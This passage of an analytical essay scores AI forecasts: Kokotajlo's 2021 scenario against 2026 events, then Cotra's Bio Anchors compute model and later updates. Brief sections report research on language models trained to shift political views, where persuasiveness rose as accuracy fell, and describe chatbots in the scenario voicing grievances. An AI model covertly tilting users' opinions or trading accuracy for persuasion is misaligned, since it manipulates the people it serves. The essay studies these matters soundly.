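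The larger gap is in 2026. AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics that year, but the 2026 chapter describes no scientific discoveries by AI. Its AIs chat, play games, run errands and persuade people. Kokotajlo may have thought discoveries belonged in the 2027 chapter he never published, but a reader of the published text would not have expected them by December 2026.

### Assistants and the people who use them

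The 2026 chapter begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." It describes AI doing various serious economic tasks, including the things people dreamed of doing with GPT-3 in 2021. Collier called the opening line very accurate, and Kokotajlo agreed that 2026 was the year of the assistant.

Evidence from later in the year supports them. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, presents the company's GPT-6 Astra as the leading model in computer use, web browsing, software engineering and professional work. This is a sales pitch, but customers were paying. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $40 billion in July 2026, twice the figure for 2025, with more than half coming from businesses.

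Most people still used AI mainly as a chatbot. Sacra counts 20 million weekly users for OpenAI's coding and work products in mid-August, about one for every fifty ChatGPT users. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users that month.

Kokotajlo underestimated the number of chatbot users, writing that "hundreds of millions" of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. His phrase still fit ChatGPT alone in late February, when it had 900 million weekly users, according to CTV News. In July, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects the later figures and May estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every app.

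| Chatbot | Company's own figure | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | 1.1 billion monthly |
| Gemini | 900 million monthly (May 2026) | 662 million monthly |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | none given |
| Claude | none published | 245 million monthly |
| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | none given |

Adding up these rows would overcount users, because many people use more than one chatbot. Google's own figure is also more than a third higher than the outside estimate, and Meta put its assistant inside apps that billions of people already had. Kokotajlo told Collier that the total was "already billions", but the published numbers don't establish that. They do support a total somewhat above a billion, so his 2021 forecast was too low, probably by a factor of two or more. It was still a bold number in 2021,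 when even China had only about 10 million active chatbot users.

He was also right about how people would use chatbots. In his story, the distinction between personal assistants and chatbots breaks down, most people ask for practical help, and many treat the chatbot as a friend.

### Coding and hacking

Kokotajlo hardly mentioned computer programming, the most important commercial use of AI agents. His closest mention was a "web dev" skill in the 2022 chapter, which would let an assistant build someone a personal website. By 2026 coding was central to the business of several AI companies. Collier described Anthropic's strengths as its business customers and Claude Code, its programming agent.

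This omission weakens an argument that Kokotajlo later made in a comment on the post. He challenged readers to name an ability that is crucial for speeding up AI research and that the scenario's 2026 AIs don't already show, at least weakly. Programming is an obvious candidate. An AI that can build a website can program to some extent, but a reader could easily finish the 2026 chapter without imagining AI agents writing much of the software at an AI company.

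He also left out hacking. In the scenario, the danger to society comes almost entirely from persuasion. But AI's ability to break into computer systems became one of the main worries about the technology in 2026, and OpenAI lists cybersecurity among the fields in which GPT-6 Astra leads.

### The new chip shortage and the stock market

Kokotajlo wrote of 2026, "We're in a new chip shortage," and explained that money was pouring into new factories, which take time to build. Memory chips fit this description closely. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The largest manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had shifted capacity to the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, leaving less for phones, cars and personal computers.

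The head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group said that even signed contracts no longer guaranteed delivery, so the company was buying chips on the open market at 30% to 50% above the contract price. He profits from high prices, but others also described a shortage. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reports that Micron had already committed most of its supply for the following year. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) traces shortages across many industries to AI demand and warns of overcapacity later.

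Kokotajlo was also right to attribute the 2026 shortage to slow factory building, although his 2024 chapter had overestimated how fast factories would be built. Herbst quotes Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who expects new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028.

The 2021 scenario gets the sequence of events wrong. Its chip shortage is "new" because an earlier one has ended and manufacturers think they have caught up with demand, but advanced AI processors never became plentiful in between. The sequence fits ordinary memory, whose price began rising sharply only in late 2025, but the scenario refers to chips in general. A forecast that AI chips would be scarce from 2023 onwards would have been more accurate.

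The stock market also behaved much as he expected. In the 2026 chapter, investors are "going crazy" over a wave of new AI companies and products. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, the largest IPO on record, and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. A month earlier, *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026) reported that gains for AI firms outweighed falls among financial, healthcare and consumer companies.

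In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) calculated that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.7% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By that measure, the market was more concentrated than in any earlier boom he compared except the nineteenth-century railways. The comparison probably exaggerates the current concentration, because his list includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, and he put this broader group into a chart that another analyst had built with a narrower one. Investors are clearly excited about AI either way, as Kokotajlo predicted for 2026. But he wrote that hype "starts to grow again" that year, after a slump that the largest companies never experienced. His chip forecast also had the right end point but included a dip that did not happen.

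### AI propaganda and a divided internet

Kokotajlo gave more space to propaganda and censorship than to almost anything else, and this is where the scenario was least accurate. In the 2024 chapter, Russia and others use language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Political campaigns train models to write content that pushes people towards a chosen opinion, using random polling to measure its effect and provide the training signal. Social media companies adjust their feeds to make users less likely to post hate speech, and chatbots nudge people towards approved views.

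In Kokotajlo's scenario, the internet has split by 2026 into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" system with its own email, social network and payment service. Western governments are paralysed, and people call it a miracle that the United States has avoided civil war. The scenario also mentions "Harris' election" in passing. Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate in 2024, which few people would have expected in 2021, but Donald Trump won.

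His view of these chapters has changed. In a comment after ChatGPT's release, he said he was a bit less worried about AI propaganda than before and thought it too early to judge. In early 2025, replying to Spicer, he admitted that "the thing with the Mormons totally didn't happen", but half-jokingly suggested that things might be on track after all, since Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social. In the 2026 interview he said of the propaganda forecast, "I think I basically missed this."

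He gave two explanations for the miss. One was that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, though he told Collier he was no longer sure this was true. The other was that he had extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to be shaping debate through moderation. He assumed they would continue with better tools and that conservatives would leave to build their own services. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Trump.

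Collier added that the story was wrong about the cause too. In it, AI makes the internet easier to personalise and censor, so people sort themselves into camps. Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky serve different political audiences, but none needed AI to attract its users. Kokotajlo said he would have claimed success if the split between X and Bluesky had gone much further, but many left-wing users stayed on X.

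He was still unsure whether the propaganda was really missing. He gave "huge error bars" for its size and thought it possible that the effect was as large as he had forecast and nobody had noticed, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He admitted that he judged public opinion from Reddit comments himself, though he knew bots could easily mislead him. A reader of the interview argued that the prediction had come true in a subtler form, through flattering chatbots, automated removal of posts and recommendation systems that shape what people see.

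Neither argument supports the forecast as written, because the propaganda in the scenario is obvious to everyone. A bipartisan movement opposes it in 2024, several countries regulate it by 2026, and people look back on 2021 as a golden age. Undetectable influence would be a different and perhaps more worrying outcome.

Collier doubted that AI could shift people's core political beliefs much. She also pointed out that companies had struggled to build chatbots with strong political leanings, because models from different countries learn from similar texts and end up with similar views on many controversial questions. Kokotajlo replied that a competent propagandist would tilt a model only slightly, so that outsiders would see nothing odd in its answers, and would measure the effect on users. He thought that the companies were probably not doing this, because nobody had blown the whistle, the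 companies seemed to be hedging between political parties, and they would find it hard to measure whether a user's opinions had moved.

Experiments published in December 2025 suggest that Kokotajlo was right about what the technology could do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual added little. One method scored possible replies by how persuasive they were likely to be and chose the best, which is close to the training signal in Kokotajlo's story. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

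In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before the 2024 American election. A chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for video advertisements. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI about politics, and a campaign would first have to persuade millions of voters to do that.

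American campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterm elections than in 2024. They and their supporters paid to promote large numbers of AI-generated advertisements, including deepfakes of real candidates saying things they never said. This is the strongest evidence in favour of the scenario's political chapters, and most assessments of those chapters were written before it appeared. But campaigns already made advertisements, and AI let them do so faster and more cheaply. No campaign is known to have trained a model on polling results, and the internet did not divide into territories around the ads.

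### What chatbots say about their feelings

The scenario ends with what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist idea that workers come to understand their shared position in society. Users ask chatbots about their feelings and desires millions of times a day. At first the chatbots give inconsistent answers, which embarrasses the companies, so training makes each one describe itself more consistently. Kokotajlo wrote that the companies would not have chatbots simply deny having feelings and desires, because users find that boring. Instead, the chatbots of 2026 describe pain and pleasure, complain that the system is rigged, and say they want humans and AIs to live in harmony. Clips of these conversations go viral.

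He rated this partly right and partly wrong. He was right that companies would at first train chatbots to deny having feelings and that this would not last. By 2026 the large companies had taken different approaches. Anthropic had written a constitution, a long document describing the character it wants Claude to have, and did not want Claude to give a scripted denial of feelings that might be false. xAI promoted Grok as truth-seeking, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT more as a tool. None of these chatbots resembles the discontented ones in the story.

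Kokotajlo had expected competition for users to push companies away from denials, but Collier thought Anthropic and xAI had acted on their developers' convictions. ChatGPT also dominated the consumer market while Anthropic mostly served businesses, so a chatbot's personality might have little effect on sales. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

The closest real event was what people called spiralism. In the summer of 2025, some users' chatbots began to produce mystical talk about spirals and awakening, which the users spread online. Kokotajlo saw this as an example of what he had described, with people looking for answers that contradicted the official ones. He did not give himself full credit because he had not foreseen that such posts would enter the training data of later models and reinforce the behaviour.

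He also valued this part of the scenario, even if its answer was half wrong, because it raised the question of what chatbots would say about themselves and who would decide it. Hardly anyone was asking this in 2021, and he said he had only thought of it because he was writing the story and had reached that point.

### Technical and political forecasts

The scenario's accuracy therefore seems to depend on the subject. Nardo (2026) went through the scenario claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, a LessWrong post from 1 December, and concluded that the technical forecasts held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The "alpha" in the title is investors' slang for an edge over the market.

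Nardo lists five successes:

- the progression from text predictors to chatbots, chain of thought and agents
- revenue that covered the cost of training
- the size of the largest training run in 2024
- the arrival of assistants in 2026
- chatbots that talk about their feelings while companies shape what they say

The four failures are the surge in propaganda, the ideological versions of the internet, the sorting of people into bubbles by censorship and personalised feeds, and the use of AI to shift political views.

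The general pattern is real, and Spicer had the same impression of the earlier chapters, but the lists make it look cleaner than it is. The four failures all belong to one storyline, so they are nearly a single mistake counted four times. Nardo leaves out the technical and industrial errors, such as training agents on games and the quick easing of the chip shortage. Nardo also omits the trade conflict over chips, a geopolitical forecast that came true, and the successful forecast about chatbots' feelings is at least as much cultural as technical. Because Nardo relied on Kokotajlo's interview and Spicer's grades, Nardo's reading is not an independent check on either.

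Nardo's explanation is that technical progress follows steady exponential trends, and forecasters gained their edge by trusting these trends even when the result sounded like science fiction. Politics has few such trends, so the same methods either can't be applied to it or give the wrong answer.

The propaganda chapters illustrate the second problem, because Kokotajlo did extrapolate. He described the frightening effects of 2026 as natural extensions of trends already under way for years. The trend in computing power continued because many companies kept finding it worth paying for, but the trend in online moderation depended heavily on a few executives and on who held power in Washington, and it reversed within about three years.

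No graph in 2021 showed that chain of thought or agents were coming. Kokotajlo predicted them by asking what someone could obviously do next with a language model. He was good at judging what would become possible, but weaker at judging what people would do with it. Game-playing companions were possible but too expensive to be worth selling. The persuasion experiments suggest that his propaganda machines were possible too, but most of the organisations that could have built them did not.

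Nardo warns that the course of AI increasingly depends on questions such as how the public responds to accidents, whether the United States and China negotiate, and whether job losses cause a backlash. Nardo thinks politics had little influence on AI until the "Mythos moment" of mid-2026, named after an Anthropic model that drew attention for its hacking ability. If so, the scenario covered an unusually favourable period for a forecaster whose strength was technology, and its success is weaker evidence about forecasts for the years after 2026.

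## How did the main compute model arrive at a date around 2050, and what did it get wrong?

Ajeya Cotra built Bio Anchors at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know when such AI might arrive. She shared the model on LessWrong on 18 September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), warned that it might contain errors and asked readers not to spread its charts on social media.

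Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train a single transformative model, meaning one whose many running copies would together amount to transformative AI. Her estimate depends on four inputs: the FLOP needed to train such a model with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms reduce that number, the price of computation, and the most anyone would spend.

### How much computation would be enough?

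Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra (2020) used the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, to estimate how much computation such a model would take to train. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* describes six ways of making this estimate, called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs before a person reaches peak productivity. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to a median of 10²⁷ because she thought the AI methods of 2020 were less efficient than a child's learning.

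The evolution anchor estimates the computation done by all animals since the first neurons. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives this as about 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The figure per animal is low because Cotra treated them all as nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that larger animals hardly affect the total.

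The genome anchor assumes a model that uses as much computation as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a model that compact.

The other three anchors assume a neural network like those of 2020, scaled up until it runs on slightly more computation than a brain. Cotra estimated the cost of training it with this formula:

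Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs, with K and α estimated from existing models. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. H might be a second for a model predicting the next word and years for a model learning to run a company.

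Cotra thought the medium-horizon anchor was the most likely. Her central value for F was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and her central value for P was 3 × 10¹⁴. With K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. The median horizon is 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, so the total is 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of single values, and her published median is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. The difference is small compared with the range across the anchors.

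| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Halving time of the requirement | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon (median 8.8 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon (median 1 year) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
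| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | more than evolution | 10% | | |

The lifetime median in the table is ten times the 10²⁷ above because Cotra then ruled out amounts of compute that developers could already afford. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would have trained a transformative model by 2020. She set the probability below that level to zero and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution.

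The weights are Cotra's judgments. She also called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, since any value from one second to several years seemed plausible to her. A researcher at Epoch AI later tried to justify the idea more rigorously. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use it in practice, because horizons are hard to measure and training methods such as starting with easier tasks can save a great deal of computation.

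### From a number of FLOP to a year

For the remaining inputs, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output. She based that limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

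The next table applies these trends to the medium-horizon anchor. It simplifies her calculation by using single values instead of distributions and assuming each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit.

| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2035 | 2 × 10³² | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
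| 2044 | 3 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | about $430 billion | 3 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the developer falls short by a factor of more than ten million. The gap narrows by a factor of about 2.6 a year and closes around 2044. By then the requirement has fallen 1,000-fold, the most Cotra allowed, and spending has reached 1% of output.

The full model uses probability distributions at every step and covers all six anchors. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, the probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was large enough.

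### How the inputs fared

In February 2026, four years after reviewing the model, Scott Alexander asked in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* how a forecast whose premises had held up so well could reach a date that now looks about twenty years too late. He compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra, and by Tom Davidson in the later Takeoff Speeds model, with Epoch AI's measurements.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation. They left out growth in the length of training runs, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts at about 1.4 times a year. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch AI estimated at 200%, a tripling.

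Cotra's projection of physical compute was very good. The projected spending of $1 billion, at the projected 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. The spending and price estimates may not each have been right, because an error in one could offset an error in the other. Still, Cotra made the projection when the most expensive known training run had cost little more than $1 million.

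Alexander gives the same number for two different quantities, which looks like a slip and needs checking. He writes that physical compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, which with a threefold gain from algorithms makes about 10.7 for effective compute. He then writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, but their forecast was for effective compute.

The match could also be a coincidence. If the modellers were right about spending and price but left out run length, they would have expected physical compute to grow about 2.6-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.4). Cotra's fastest rate of algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two years, which is equivalent to a further 1.4-fold growth a year and brings the total back to 3.6.

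Other evidence suggests that the modellers expected effective compute to grow by less than 3.6 times a year and that it actually grew by more than 10.7 times. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.6 times a year for the medium-horizon anchor, and John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, put the expected growth in that model at about 2.5 times. Epoch AI has measured nearly fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which combined with threefold algorithmic progress gives about 14 times a year. The yearly growth factor was therefore at least three times what the modellers expected, and perhaps more than five times.

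Cotra's report also contains informal predictions that its growth rates don't include, and some were good. In July 2020 she described automating customer service calls by training a model on internet text, fine-tuning it on transcripts, and then improving it by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way. She suggested training programming models on signals such as whether the code runs and passes its tests, which is now a standard way to train coding agents. She also thought developers might train models to take short steps of reasoning and string them together.

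### Why a study of image classifiers misled the estimate

Cotra said she had spent less time on her figure for algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mostly on one paper for it.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, the best-known program of 2012 for recognising objects in photographs. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen by a factor of 44. It had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year.

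AlexNet's performance was an old target that had become easy to match by 2019. Alexander says later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard. Easy tasks have little room left for improvement, while at the frontier a new method may achieve something that the old one could hardly reach with any amount of compute.

Chess shows the same effect. In a discussion quoted in Alexander's 2022 essay, Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, estimated that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. By that measure, better hardware mattered far more than better software. But software matters much more if the target is the 2015 standard, because a 1995 program can't reach it just by running on bigger computers.

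Cotra then adjusted the figure in the wrong direction, lengthening the halving time from 16 months to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She added that many readers would want to change her estimate and that some would shorten it. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair comparison because growth rates compound, about 70% of the gap between her 30% a year and the measured 200% comes from the study's slower rate and about 30% from her adjustment.

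The measured rate is uncertain. Critics of Epoch AI's method think it may confuse making existing models more efficient with making the next generation better. Crox used growth of only 1.5 times a year in his most cautious scenario.

Alexander focuses on the speed of algorithmic progress, but Cotra's limits on total progress also mattered. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed algorithms to reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000 by the end of the century. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years, by about 2026.

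In the simplified calculation above, the limit on algorithmic progress largely determines the date. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and physical compute grows 3.6 times a year, but the limits on algorithmic progress and spending stay in place. The requirement quickly falls to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP and stops there, and the budget soon reaches 1% of output. After that, the developer mostly has to wait for computation to get cheaper, and the date is still about 2044. If the limit on algorithmic progress is also removed, the date moves to about 2030. In the full model, a faster rate would still bring forward some of the anchors that require less compute.

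In 2022 Alexander replaced Cotra's halving time for algorithmic progress with 1.5 years, close to the rate for image classifiers. He also made several changes that pushed the date later, such as slower falls in price and a spending limit of 0.1% of output. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Because he changed so much at once, the test could not have shown how much each input mattered, which helps explain why the model had seemed insensitive to its figure for algorithmic progress.

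### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, published in 2023, keeps Cotra's framework of required and affordable compute but lets AI speed up its own development. As training runs grow, AI can do a larger share of economic tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. When it can do about 6% of tasks, investors notice its potential and spend much more.

Davidson assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. An AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times less, and one able to do 1% would need 100 times less than that. The interactive version of the model gives full automation in 2040 with its default settings. Alexander gives the model's median as 2043.

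In 2025, Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's, which raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12. He also estimated that the best systems of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put those systems at roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP and applied Davidson's rule that going from 1% to full automation takes a millionfold increase. This implied that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed.

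| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The better growth rates alone move the date five or six years earlier, which is only about half of the total change. The lower requirement alone moves it eight years earlier. The effects overlap, so once the requirement is lowered, the better growth rates move the date only another three or four years earlier.

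Alexander writes that when Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's numbers, it predicted AGI in 2030, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to current forecasts. Crox's results don't support this. The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios, all of which include both changes and two of which also include a gradual slowdown in growth. In the most aggressive scenario, AI can do every economic task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. The central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, and the cautious one gives 2035.

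The lower requirement is less well supported than the growth rates. Crox said the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data. He relied partly on tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which late-2024 models matched researchers who had worked on a task for about four hours. He also considered estimates from 1% to 10%.

Crox's lower requirement is fairly close to Cotra's. His figure assumes 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the equivalent figure for 2020 algorithms is about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Much of the correction to Davidson's model came from his much higher starting number, which Cotra's central anchor did not require.

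Davidson's model also makes a doubtful assumption about how automation spreads. Its code calculates the compute needed for early automation from the requirement for full automation and the gap between 20% and full automation. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged. The compute needed to automate 5% of tasks then falls about twelvefold, and investors notice AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. Evidence that the last tasks are hard should not make the first ones easier. This is a reason to treat the precise years in Crox's dates with caution, though it does not make the dates wrong.

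### Did the anchors have any bearing on the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in an argument that Alexander's 2022 essay quotes at length. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power, projected the growth of computers and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached the projected speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

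Cotra's model could explain why Moravec's forecast failed, because he had counted the computation needed to run an AI but not the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought the problem was the comparison with the brain itself. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they probably use computation differently too, and that if forecasters know neither how the brain uses it nor how the first AGI will, they can't estimate one from the other.

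He also denied that anyone could summarise the effect of new ideas as a steady fall in the computing power required. Cotra estimated that algorithms had become perhaps 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with 50 times as much computing power, which he thought plainly false. He expected the builders of AGI to use an approach that no one had yet thought of, and he expected such discoveries to bring the date forward.

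Others defended the use of compute. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that computing power had grown far more than the number of researchers, and that much software progress came from having more computing power for experiments. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm works well only within a certain range of compute, beyond which more compute helps little. If he is right, new algorithms matter because they let developers keep using more compute, and a forecaster can still treat compute as the main driver. This is a partial reply to Yudkowsky's objection, since old methods would fail at modern scale even if compute drove most of the progress.

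Yudkowsky also suspected Cotra's date because forecasters have often put human-level AI about thirty years ahead, whatever the year, and her median was 32 years ahead. Several people checked this pattern against a collection of past forecasts. The results depended heavily on how they treated predictions for dates after 2100. When Matthew Barnett left those out, the typical forecast was 25 years ahead. The pattern is a reason to be suspicious of Cotra's date, but it doesn't settle whether she was influenced by it.

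The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the long, complicated report mostly repeated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law. He added in passing that its figure for algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. He praised Cotra for saying how little time she had spent on that figure, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things.

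The simplified calculation supports him more than Alexander does. Between 2025 and 2044, cheaper computation closes only about a third of the gap, so the model depends on more than that assumption. But once spending and algorithms reach their limits, little besides cheaper computation can bring the date closer. If the price halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, the medium-horizon anchor's date moves from 2044 to about 2050.

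Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two inputs could decide the result. He notes that AI has improved mostly through more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed, without the radical new approach that Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Yudkowsky was still right that the date would come earlier than 2050. Alexander defends the anchors on the practical grounds that the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and that removing all but the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result.

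The weights support this, with 35% on possibilities that require less compute and 35% on ones that require more. This shows that the evolution anchor did little harm, but it gives no independent reason to think that the medium-horizon anchor was right.

Soon after Alexander's retrospective, a reply on LessWrong pressed this point by comparing the model to a rough estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States, made by multiplying several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. The method fails when one guess has no connection to reality. Averaging several methods helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the reply argued that the inclusion of nematodes showed that Cotra's were not. It added that someone who can seriously propose a number based on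 nematodes may have chosen the other numbers no better.

This criticism is too harsh. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% weight because she wanted an extreme upper estimate, and a forecaster can include an extreme case without believing it. The author's criticism of the compute requirement is stronger, since that input is the hardest to estimate and accounts for about half of the change in date in Crox's update. Alexander's account overstates how much of the failure came from a single wrong growth rate.

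The reply also disputes whether the basic approach to AI has changed. Models such as o1 improve by thinking for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model does not count, and the author thinks this is the sort of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander agrees that there was a change around 2024 but thinks it too small to explain an error of twenty years. One commenter added that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep scaling it up for long as they did with training. The dispute is partly about how large a change must be to count as a new approach, which Yudkowsky had not specified in advance.

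The reply declares Yudkowsky the winner. He was right about the direction of the error, but he gave few numbers of his own. The best known is a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. Transformative AI has not arrived, so that date is untested too.

### The low probability of early dates

Bio Anchors had a late median and gave little weight to early dates, with an 8% probability that AI would transform the economy before 2030.

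In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, attributed the late date partly to Cotra's use of single fixed numbers for the halving times for price and algorithms, even though she had given the required compute a broad distribution. A model that allowed for the chance of much faster algorithmic progress would have given more weight to the 2020s and 2030s. His own inputs, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, made 2025 to 2040 the most likely period but left considerable weight on later dates. Kokotajlo had also changed Cotra's inputs and recalls getting a median of about 2030.

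Cotra thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because unexpected obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that had enough compute. She thought it underestimated the chance by later dates, since researchers would have found other routes to it by then.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that her 2020 model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, both close to her overall view at the time. By the 2022 update, her own median had moved to 2040. Alexander guessed in 2026 that her median was probably earlier still.

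## What did the economic and statistical models say, and can they be scored yet?

The weakest input to Bio Anchors was its estimate of how much computation would be enough for transformative AI. Other forecasters avoided that estimate by starting from different evidence, such as the history of economic growth or the number of years researchers had already spent on AI. David Roodman and Tom Davidson worked on such models at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had built Bio Anchors. The Yale economist William Nordhaus searched American economic data for signs of an approaching break in growth.

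### A curve fitted to 12,000 years of output

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings took thousands of years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for a curve that captures this speeding up. The technical version, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, rests on an equation that can be written informally as:

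Growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

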